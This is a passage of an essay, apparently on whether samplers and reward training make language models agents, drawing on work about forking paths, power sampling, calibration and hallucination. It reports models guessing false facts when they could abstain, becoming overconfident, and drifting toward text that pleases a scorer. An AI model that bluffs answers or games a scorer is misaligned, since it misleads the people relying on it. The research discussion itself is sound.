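Each token that a chatbot's sampler selects becomes part of the input for every later step, so a single selection can affect the rest of the reply. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how large this effect can be. They took a reply from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and, at each position, tried every alternative token to which the model had given a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten per position. They had the model write 30 new continuations from each alternative and used a second model to extract the final answers. This let them track how the probability of each answer changed along the original reply and test statistically for sudden jumps.

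In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all the probability was on Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. With "Robin" at that position instead, the likely answers were completely different.

In a physics question, the model wrote an equation whose correct result is 8.9 m/s², but it began the next number with "9" and gave 9.8, the familiar value for gravity on Earth. The token "9" had a probability of 54 percent and "8" had 29 percent. Greedy decoding would choose "9" every time, while ordinary sampling would choose "8" in about three runs out of ten. Other forks occurred where a reader would not expect a decision, such as at an opening bracket before an inessential remark.

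The frequency of jumps depended heavily on the task. At least one appeared in 63 percent of replies when the model had to join the last letters of four names, in 43 percent on a broad test of knowledge, and in 27 to 32 percent on two sets of maths problems and a set of multi-step factual questions. The figure was 7 percent for short stories with prescribed endings and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips. This method misses forks that the original reply passed without taking. Counting those too, the researchers estimated that a reply had on average a 13 to 33 percent chance, depending on the task, of reaching its end without a draw that would greatly change the likely answer. These results come from one old model and 30 questions per task.

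At most positions, though, the sampler has almost nothing to do. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, gave problems from an American mathematics competition to Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, and measured the entropy of more than a million next-token distributions:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Just over half of the distributions had an entropy below 0.01, so the top token had a probability well over 99 percent. Only a fifth were above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a 60–40 split between two tokens. The lunch example at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.83. The uncertain positions often held words that open a new step in the reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "because". The most predictable tokens tended to complete a word, a formula or a piece of code.

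Wang and colleagues then varied the temperature at the uncertain fifth of positions while keeping it at 1 elsewhere, and vice versa. Lowering it at the uncertain positions hurt the model's results much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the uncertain positions improved the results, whereas raising it elsewhere could turn the text into nonsense. They also trained models by reward on only the uncertain fifth of tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this worked about as well as training on all the tokens, and for a 32-billion-parameter model it added 11 points on the 2025 competition.

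When the network makes several continuations likely, the sampler determines which one the reply follows. This gives it a large influence on the answer, but it doesn't direct the answer toward a particular outcome. If a hiker tosses a coin at every crossroads, the coin affects where she spends the night but carries no information about where the paths lead. Similarly, an ordinary draw uses only the probabilities of the next token, with no information about where each continuation leads.

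Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they say to some degree, whereas language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly". Someone who means to begin a story in a hotel but accidentally says "hole" is unlikely to change the story to fit the mistake, but a model might. They allow that people may also fork when they invent a story one sentence at a time, and that models with hidden reasoning may be different. Reasoning models can also reconsider partway through their text, often beginning with "wait", which was a typical high-entropy word in the mathematics data. A later draw can therefore lead the model to undo what an earlier one did.

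### How complicated can a sampler get?

A sampler can draw more than one reply. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n complete replies, a scorer rates them, and the program shows the user only the highest-rated one. The scorer might be a second model or a program that runs tests. Suppose each reply has a 20 percent chance of being right and the scorer always recognises a right answer. With ten replies, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If the scorer rates replies at random, the chance stays at 20 percent. The improvement over a single draw therefore comes entirely from the scorer, but the scorer's biases also affect the result. If it slightly overrates long replies, a larger n gives it more extremely long replies to pick from.

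Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improve a model's answers without a separate scorer. Their method, power sampling, uses only the model's own probabilities, but applies them to whole passages. It raises the probability of each passage to a power α and rescales the results, which favours passages that were already probable. Lowering the temperature sounds like the same thing, but it works on one token at a time. In their example, a text consists of two tokens, each "a" or "b". The sequence "ab" has a probability of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has zero. (These add up to 0.9, but only their relative sizes matter.)

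At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probability of each first token. This gives "a" a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and "b" a weight of 0.50² = 0.25, so the program favours "b". Power sampling with α = 2 instead squares the probability of each whole sequence, then adds the squares for sequences that start with the same token. This gives "a" a weight of 0.16 and "b" a weight of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so the method favours "a", which leads to the most probable sequence. Karan and Du describe this as an "implicit bias towards planning".

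Nobody can compute this sum over every possible reply, so the program approximates it by revising its text, using a statistical procedure from 1953. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it and compares the two versions. It usually keeps the more probable version but sometimes keeps the other, which stops it from getting stuck. With α = 4, a rewrite half as probable as the current text replaces it one time in sixteen, ignoring a correction for how likely the program was to propose each version. After ten attempts, it adds another block and repeats the process.

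The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, solved with each method. The first three rows are for the same network with different samplers. The last row is for the model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | Competition maths | Programming | Advanced science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draws | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
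| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Training by reward | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

A different sampler raised the mathematics score by 25 points without any change to the model's parameters. About three quarters of that gain came from lowering the temperature. Power sampling added the rest, but it generated almost nine times as many tokens. On a coding task like the one pbloem proposed, an observer would see a clear improvement and might well credit it to the model's training.

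The comparison with training is weaker evidence, because it covers one training method and three small models. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling beat the trained version by 60 points on programming. The training was on mathematics and lowered the model's programming score, which accounts for about 8 of those points. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) takes the same idea further, using entropy to guide the resampling.

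Raising α gradually turns sampling into search, with no particular value at which the search begins. At α = 1, the method amounts to ordinary sampling. As α grows without limit, the program accepts every rewrite that makes the text more probable and rejects every one that makes it less probable. This is hill climbing, a textbook search method. The best results came from α = 4, since the most probable text isn't always the best reasoning.

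A more useful test is whether the program compares alternatives by how they turned out and keeps one for that reason. Best-of-n and power sampling pass this test, while a single draw does not. Power sampling can also go back and try another route. But passing shows only that the program searches for something, which may not be a good answer. Power sampling searches for text that is probable under the base model, which means typical text. This helps with mathematics because correct reasoning tends to be more probable in these models. On a question that most people get wrong, it would presumably lead to the popular mistake.

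In best-of-n, the standard for judging replies usually comes from the people who built the scorer. This need not count against agency. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper on agents with limited computing power, treats the function that rates outcomes as external to the agent. The function defines the designer's problem, and the agent doesn't have to represent it. A builder who works from an architect's drawings is also an agent, but she adjusts her work to the drawings. The network writes its ten replies in the same way whatever the scorer rewards, so only the network and the scorer together steer toward a high score.

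If there is no limit on a sampler's complexity, almost anything that picks one option out of many could be called a sampler. An editor who reads ten drafts from a model and prints the best one is doing best-of-n sampling with a very complicated scorer. We could also describe a chess program as a model that gives every legal move equal probability, followed by a sampler that looks twenty moves ahead. The editor is an agent, so adding a selection procedure can add agency if the procedure is complicated enough. abucci could answer that the editor lives in a large world and a scoring program doesn't, but then the objection would rest entirely on the large world and not on sampling.

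### Displaying an answer or acting on it

Well before chatbots, people argued about whether a program's last step makes it an agent. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an AI-risk research organisation for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. By his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then presents the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which shows a route but leaves the driving to the user.

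The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* argues that if tools and agents differ only in the last step, anyone could turn a tool into an agent by replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan".

A phone keyboard that suggests "soup", "rice" and "fish" is a tool in this sense, and the user selects the word. If a sampler selects each word instead, the program writes the whole message. The sampler is therefore more important than abucci allows, because it takes over a step that a person would otherwise perform. But a base model calculates only which words are likely, whereas Karnofsky's programs calculate which action is best by some measure. A base model with a sampler therefore acts without having calculated what would be worth doing.

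Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the organisation Karnofsky had criticised, replied that the distinction matters less than it seems to. Both kinds of program would need a model of the world and a way to search through plans, and building these is most of the difficulty. Displaying a plan is also not always harmless, since a program that selects the explanation that will best inform the user is already selecting an output for its effect on a person. Karnofsky had written that tools ought to be "our default picture" of how general AI would work. According to the summary in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Yudkowsky thought it far from obvious that developers would or should build it that way.

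His reply partly supports abucci, because it means we can learn little from the last step about what happens before it. But it also makes the last step harder to dismiss. For a chatbot, showing the user a reply is already an action, even if no other software carries out what the reply says.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that a program can also use methods for selecting actions to improve its own thinking, for instance by selecting which data to learn from or how long to compute. Power sampling, a modest case of this, improves answers by selecting and rejecting passages before anyone sees them. A system that displays only its final text, and so looks like a tool, may have made thousands of such selections to produce it.

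### Where the system ends

In best-of-n, the network and the scorer together steer toward a high score, but the network alone doesn't, so whether the system counts as an agent depends on which parts we include. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from pictures of the screen, which other software shrinks first. An engineer can count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment without changing how the program learns. But some quantities that theorists rely on, such as the best average score achievable from a given situation, may change with the boundary.

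In an extreme version, the engineer also counts the game's pseudo-random generator as part of the environment's state, so every event in the game follows from the state. The ideal player under this description would know the result of every random event in advance. Real players don't know these results, so their best strategy may be quite different.

Jiang is writing about a generator inside the game, not one that selects the player's actions, but his point extends to a language model's sampler. The same machine can be described differently depending on what we count as part of the system. If we count only the network, the system always produces the same probabilities for the same text, and the random draw is part of its environment. If we include the sampler, the system produces words, which vary from run to run. If we also include the seed, the words are the same every time.

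According to Abel and colleagues, an observer has to settle four things before calling anything an agent: where its boundary lies, and what counts as the source of an action, as a meaningful goal and as adapting. They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of her, depending on what she is doing. Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, and can be said to have the goal of doing so. A policy may seem adaptive because its output varies with the input, or fixed because the same input always produces the same output. They regard all four choices as arbitrary and conclude that whether something is an agent depends on how the observer makes them.

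This resolves some of the disagreement on Mastodon. abucci was writing about a component that someone adds to a system, and pbloem about a trained model operating in an environment, so both could be right.

But something can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, and physicists can convert either description into the other. Abel and colleagues don't offer such a conversion. They acknowledge that they haven't defined a frame mathematically or proved their main claim. They also leave open how to choose among frames, although they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one principle.

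Some facts also stay the same wherever we draw the boundary. One, as Jiang points out, is the average score of a given policy from the usual starting conditions. So how often a chatbot with a particular sampler fixes a bug doesn't depend on what we choose to call the agent.

Redrawing the boundary would not satisfy Keshet either. He would presumably deny that the network, the network with its sampler, or the entire data centre has intrinsic meaning. He and List disagree about what it takes to have a belief or a goal. Abel and colleagues would say that the two men use different frames, but Keshet and List would each still have to defend his own.

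Stating which parts count as the system makes it easier to notice when someone changes them halfway through an argument. Someone who counts neural noise as part of a human needs a reason to leave the sampler out of the chatbot. If a scorer picked the chatbot's answer from ten attempts, anyone who praises the chatbot for finding that answer has to count the scorer as part of the chatbot.

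## Whether training by reward turns predictions into decisions

Training by reward uses a scorer to change the network's parameters, so the finished model tends to give high-scoring answers even when no scorer is present. Using a scorer only to pick the best of ten answers leaves the parameters unchanged. pbloem thinks training by reward makes the model behave more like an agent than a predictor.

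As an example, pbloem uses his own birthday, supposing that the date isn't in the training data. He says a next-token predictor represents its uncertainty by giving all dates the same probability, and sampling then produces a false date. A model trained by reward instead settles on a definite reply, ideally "I don't know", which expresses the uncertainty in words rather than in the probabilities.

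### An unknown birthday

abucci objected that a language model gives probabilities for tokens, not for dates. That is true, but the probability of a date is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the one implies the other. The objection to the even spread is better. Neural networks fill gaps by interpolating between similar cases. If the training text gives Ted's birthday as 1 January 1982, a question about Ned will probably put extra weight on that date.

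pbloem can give up the even spread without losing much. If the model gave 1 January a probability of 10 percent simply because of Ted, almost every date it named for pbloem would still be false.

abucci's other objection is more serious. Reinforcement learning won't produce "I don't know" unless that reply is available and the reward function favours it: "if you rig the system to do this, then it might". Availability is easy for a language model. Its action space contains every token, and softmax gives each one some probability, so the sentence "I don't know" always has some chance of appearing. Whether training makes it more likely depends on the scoring.

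In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek had already trained this model by reward, so this training evidently doesn't guarantee the reply pbloem hopes for.

### Learning from sampled replies

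In next-token training, the program has the token that really came next and can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect that token's probability. The network always receives the real text so far, even where it would have written something else. Keshet's statement that "sampling is not used during training" is correct for this stage. In training by reward, the model first writes its own replies, and a sampler selects their tokens. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, AI companies spent a growing share of their training budgets during 2024 on the steps after next-token training, many of which use reinforcement learning.

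Suppose a base model says "I don't know" 5 percent of the time when someone asks for an unfamiliar birthday, and otherwise names a date. The training program has it answer 20 times. A scorer gives 1 to a correct date, 0 to "I don't know" and −1 to a false date. A typical batch contains 19 false dates and one "I don't know", so the average score is −0.95. The "I don't know" is 0.95 above the average and each false date is 0.05 below it, so the program adjusts the parameters to make "I don't know" more probable and the false dates slightly less probable. It then samples again from the adjusted model.

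The program can't treat the score like the probability of a known next token, because the score depends on which words the sampler happened to select and can jump when a single word changes. A standard formula gets round this:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}[\,r(y)\, \nabla \ln p(y)\,]$$

Here $y$ is a reply, $p(y)$ is its probability and $r(y)$ is its score. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sampled replies, and $\nabla$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase what follows it. To estimate the right-hand side, the program finds the direction that would make each sampled reply more probable, multiplies it by the reply's score and averages the results. Subtracting the average score first, as in the birthday example, makes the estimate less noisy without changing the quantity being estimated. The calculation uses the scores but requires no information about how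 the scorer works.

pbloem had this procedure in mind when he told ngaylinn that reinforcement learning here is "really just a gradient estimator". It needs an action space and a reward signal, but no explicit model of the problem. That is a rather deflationary thing for him to say, since it means that the name of the method tells us nothing about whether the result is an agent.

In this kind of training, unlike in the finished chatbot, the sampler supplies different replies for the scorer to compare. If all 20 replies were the same, as they would be under greedy decoding, none would score above the average and the model would learn nothing. It also learns nothing from a batch that contains only false dates. If the model abstains 5 percent of the time, 36 percent of batches contain no "I don't know", and if it abstains 0.1 percent of the time, 98 percent contain none. The scorer can't reward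 a reply that the sampler never selects, so abucci's condition about availability matters in practice.

### How far the scores move the probabilities

If developers train only for a high score, the model may drift toward strange text that happens to please the scorer. They often limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

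where $p_0$ is the starting model, here the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't bring any gain. The quantity $r(y) - \beta \ln(p(y)/p_0(y))$ must therefore be the same for every reply, which gives

$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

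In other words, the new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$.

For the birthday, suppose the base model gives "I don't know" 5 percent and spreads the other 95 percent evenly over 365 dates. The model has no information about which date is right, so every date earns the same average reward. With 1 point for the right date and −1 for a wrong one, that average is 1/365 − 364/365, or −0.995. At β = 0.2, the exponential of −0.995/0.2 is 0.0069. The dates together get a weight of 0.95 × 0.0069, or 0.0066, while "I don't know" keeps its weight of 0.05 because its reward is zero. Its new probability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0066), or about 88 percent.

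Now suppose the scorer gives 0 to a wrong date as well. A date then earns 1/365 on average, which is slightly more than abstention earns, and "I don't know" stays near 5 percent. The table gives its probability for three values of β:

| β | Wrong date scores −1 | Wrong date scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 5% |

The average reward is the right quantity for people whose birthdays the model can't work out. If training repeated the question about one person, the correct date would score 1 every time. With β = 0.2 and a reward of −1 for mistakes, the model would learn the birthday and end up giving that date about 87 percent of the probability.

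abucci is therefore right that the scoring rule makes the difference. But people also learn when to admit ignorance from how others treat their mistakes. Kalai and colleagues remark that students who bluff in exams learn the value of expressing uncertainty later, "in the school of hard knocks". If that doesn't stop a person's "I don't know" from being a decision, the scorer's influence can't by itself stop a model's from being one.

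The trained model still produces a distribution. The most likely reply has a probability of 88 percent, so roughly one reply in eight names a date, and the dates are as evenly spread as before. Training has made one reply much more likely, but the sampler still selects each reply.

A sampler could also make the model settle on one reply without reward training. "I don't know" is already the most probable reply in the base model, at 5 percent against 0.26 percent for each date. Power sampling with α = 4, which shifts probability towards replies that were already probable, would raise it to 99.7 percent. But if the base model gave 1 January 10 percent because of Ted, power sampling would put about 94 percent on 1 January. Reward training with the penalty for mistakes would still put 88 percent on "I don't know", because 1 January is no more likely than any other date to be pbloem's birthday.

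A chatbot trained by either method would pass pbloem's test of whether it picks one option and sticks with it. Only training by reward would make the choice depend on what happens when the answer is wrong, and that dependence is better evidence of agency than sticking with one option.

### What models do when they don't know

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she predicts a 70 percent chance of rain. Next-token training tends to make base models calibrated in a similar sense, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could improve its predictions by rescaling them.

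Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model must sometimes state falsehoods about facts that no pattern connects. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20 percent of birthday questions. The model rarely gets Einstein's birthday wrong, because the text repeats that date often. abucci's claim that a correct date is "always a matter of chance" is therefore too strong.

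Training by reward can stop a model's probabilities from matching its chance of being right. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, and training rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.2 for moving away from the original model, the optimal policy gives the first answer 80 percent, although it is still right only 60 percent of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-4 also became less calibrated during the later stages of its training, when the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

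This makes it fairly clear what it means for reward to turn predictions into decisions. The base model's 60 percent is an estimate of how often an answer is right, while the trained model's 80 percent is only the rate at which it will give that answer. But a loaded die also has probabilities that aren't forecasts, so this change can't be enough to make a model an agent.

Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing partly because developers judge them by benchmarks that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess can't score worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Developers use these benchmarks to select methods and models, though not necessarily as the scores in training.

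The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 1 makes the threshold 50 percent, and a penalty of 9 makes it 90 percent. Even a penalty of 1/300 of a point would make it unwise to guess a birthday one knows nothing about.

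OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of a scoring rule, but it shows how differently reward-trained models can respond to questions they can't answer correctly.

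In a larger comparison, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). The published scores imply that when the prompt didn't mention scoring, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1 percent of the questions, Grok 4 on 4 percent, GPT-5 on 7 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33 percent.

The researchers then gave the models the scoring rule. All four abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose. With a penalty of one point per error, stating the rule improved GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Nobody changed the models' parameters, so the models changed their behaviour in response to new consequences stated in words. This is some evidence of agency by the test Kenton and colleagues proposed.

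The models adjusted too little, however. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. They seem to have adjusted in the right direction without calculating how much to adjust.

Another part of the experiment used random variation to detect uncertain answers. The model wrote two independent answers, compared them and abstained if they disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this reduced GPT-5's errors from about 44 to 14 percent of the questions, though its accuracy also fell from 49 to 42 percent. The method would probably have detected the problem with DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays. But it relies on uncertain answers varying between runs, so a model that gave the same false date each time would pass the check.

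### Fewer kinds of answer

Training by reward can narrow a model's replies even where variety is useful. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), Peter West and Christopher Potts found that models trained further to be helpful were worse than their base versions at tasks that call for unpredictability. The further-trained models favoured 7 when asked for random numbers, and in some situations in games such as rock-paper-scissors their next move was almost fully predictable.

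Rock-paper-scissors is a problem for pbloem's contrast between hedging and picking. A player who always picks rock loses to anyone who notices. The best strategy against a clever opponent is to play each move a third of the time, so a competent agent hedges over all its actions. Settling on one action is therefore a good sign of agency only when the situation calls for it.

Variety can remain at the penalised optimum. If two jokes earn the same reward and one was twice as probable as the other in the base model, it remains twice as probable after training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) traces part of the loss of variety to raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. Even a slight preference gives typical replies a higher reward, and a small β magnifies the difference.

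They also recovered some of the variety by asking a model for several replies together with a probability for each. This raised the diversity of its creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times what direct requests produced. The result fits pbloem's remark about uncertainty moving into the content of the answer, since a model that nearly always tells the same joke can still list others and give a probability for each.

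### New abilities or better use of old ones

Training by reward may improve a model partly by using abilities the base model already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many.

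Training by reward can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and a harder one 2 percent of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 11 percent on average and the trained model 45 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

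The formula for the penalised optimum supports this, because it only multiplies probabilities that the base model already had. At β = 0.2, if one reply scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. That can make a rare reply much more likely, but a reply that had a chance of one in a trillion would still almost never appear. Some recent training omits the penalty, which removes this limit, but a good reply must still be sampled before it can be rewarded.

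*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that after longer training, of more than 2,000 steps, a small model solved some kinds of puzzle that its starting version failed however often it tried. The starting version had already learned to reason by imitating a larger model, so the comparison wasn't with a pure text predictor. In another reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained model kept an advantage even with many attempts.

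Even if Yue and colleagues are completely right, pbloem could still say that training made the model more of an agent. Someone who learns to check her work before handing it in may gain no new mathematical ability, but she pursues the right answer more effectively. This makes her more goal-directed in the sense that Everitt and colleagues measured, and the same is true of a model whose probabilities shift toward methods that succeed.

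### Butlin's argument

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin explains why training by reward might produce agents when other training doesn't. He begins with Fred Dretske's account of action. Part of a bird's visual system responds to red pellets. If the bird finds the pellets good to eat, it learns to peck whenever that response occurs. Dretske then counts the pecking as an action, because learning has given an internal sign of the pellets control over it.

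Butlin objects that this account would make AlexNet an agent. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to label photographs by comparing its labels with the correct ones. Its training connected an internal pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas to the label "panda", much as the bird's experience connected seeing pellets to pecking. But labelling one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next, so AlexNet couldn't learn to produce a label to influence what followed.

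He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning what an output makes possible later. Take a program that learns to fix bugs. Running the tests earns nothing in itself, but the error message makes a successful fix more likely. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total future reward from each action and corrects it by

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

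where R is the immediate reward, $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate for the action just taken, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the situation that followed. The number γ, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. If running the tests has an estimate of 0.2, the next step has an estimate of 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the correction is 0 + 0.72 − 0.2, or 0.52. The program raises its estimate for running the tests, although that step earned no points, because of where it led.

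Base models fail Butlin's condition. When a base model generates text, each token it writes becomes part of its next input. During next-token training, its outputs didn't affect its later inputs, so it had no opportunity to learn to write one word to make a better one possible later. Butlin mentions that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, but doesn't say whether that made it an agent.

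Butlin's criteria give different results depending on what we count as an output. If the output is a whole reply, much chatbot training consists of one prompt, one reply and one score, and the next prompt doesn't depend on the reply. Butlin says systems trained this way are not generally agents. But if each token is an output, every token changes the input for the next one, and the score for the whole reply can reward an early token for what it led to. Abel and colleagues would presumably see this as another choice of frame.

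The birthday example therefore gives pbloem weak support, because answering "I don't know" makes nothing further possible. His coding example is better, because a model that learns to run the tests, read the result and revise its code is using the effects of its outputs on something other than its own text.

However, Butlin's account is hard to reconcile with judging agency from behaviour. If engineers trained a second model to imitate the coding model until the two behaved identically, Butlin would call only the coding model an agent, because only it learned from the consequences of its outputs. He also thinks that a trained model remains an agent after its parameters are frozen, since its outputs still result from that learning. Kenton and colleagues usually count only the training process as an agent when the parameters are frozen.

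In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) thinks that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A chatbot would come close to this if it predicted how a user would respond to several possible replies, judged the resulting conversations and chose a reply on that basis. Ordinary training by reward doesn't ensure that a model does anything like this.

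### Whose goal is it?

The obvious objection to Butlin is that the goals still belong to the trainers. People write the scoring rule, and changing it changes what the model does, as the birthday calculation showed. Jaeger likewise thinks that people supply a program's goals from outside, and abucci said that replacing a next-token predictor with a "next-high-reward-action predictor" doesn't remove its basic limitations.

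Butlin argues that learning from feedback can establish what something is supposed to do, just as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood by favouring hearts that did so. He also argues that the right kind of learning gives a goal to the whole system and not only a function to a part. But he notes that not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A gas leak may go unmended because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Anyone who argues that trained models are agents therefore has to explain why rewarded behaviour has a function, as a heart does, when the leak has none.

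A model's goals, if it has any, can also differ from what its trainers wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a wrong answer below an abstention, yet its models still guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to how developers score them. Trainers control the score but don't fully control what a model learns from it. This weakens the claim that the model's goals are simply its trainers' goals, but it doesn't prove that the model has goals of its own, since a badly adjusted thermostat also fails to do what its owner wants.

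Researchers could separate the two explanations better than the existing results do by training two copies of one base model on the same questions and penalizing wrong answers in only one copy. They could then test both copies on subjects that were absent from the training, with stated penalties that the training never used. The results would support pbloem's view if the penalized copy abstained mostly where it was likely to be wrong, and adjusted its threshold when the stated penalty changed. If it instead refused every birthday question, even Einstein's, and kept guessing the heights of bridges, abucci could fairly say that training had only made one kind of sentence more probable.

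## Whether a chatbot's world is small

Even if the penalized copy in that experiment behaved as pbloem hopes, it would only have answered quiz questions that people chose and scored, so abucci could say the model was still in a small world.

A chatbot's world could be small because there are few things it can say, because people have fully specified its problems in advance, or because its words have no effect outside the conversation. One of these can be true without the others. A juror, for example, has only two possible verdicts, but nobody could list beforehand everything that might matter at the trial, and the verdict may send someone to prison.

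### Counting the possible replies

abucci objected that a sampler's options are all laid down in advance. There are certainly a lot of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible replies of 100 tokens is

$$100{,}000^{100} = (10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$$

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. It is fairer to compare a move with a single token than with a whole reply, but a model choosing among 100,000 tokens still has nearly 3,000 times as many options. If every turn offered 35 legal moves, a chess game would need 162 moves by each player to have as many possible courses as a 100-token reply.

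Nearly all of these replies are gibberish, and the model gives them almost no probability. If the average entropy per token is H, most of the probability falls on roughly $e^{100H}$ replies. When H is 0.3, that is $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. The number of possible replies also depends on the sampler's settings. Top-k sampling with k = 50 leaves at most $50^{100}$, about $10^{170}$, and greedy decoding leaves one. If the number of possible outputs made a system an agent, an engineer could make it more of an agent by raising k.

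Jaeger could accept all of these numbers, because he allows a small world to be "astronomically vast" as long as somebody has made its variables and rules explicit. He considers a problem well-defined if it has a starting state, a target state and a finite set of computations that might lead from one to the other. There may be far too many possibilities for anyone to examine, as in chess.

But a complete list of outputs doesn't make a problem well-defined either, because it leaves out their consequences. The effect of the words "order 40 tungsten cubes" depends on who reads them, whether the supplier has any cubes and whether anybody wants one. So neither the fixed vocabulary nor the huge number of possible replies establishes whether a chatbot's world is small in Jaeger's sense.

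### A port with a specification

Some of the work people now give language models is close to well-defined. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, and in 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude translate it into Rust. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic had bought Bun, that he works at Anthropic and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job, so his account is not independent.

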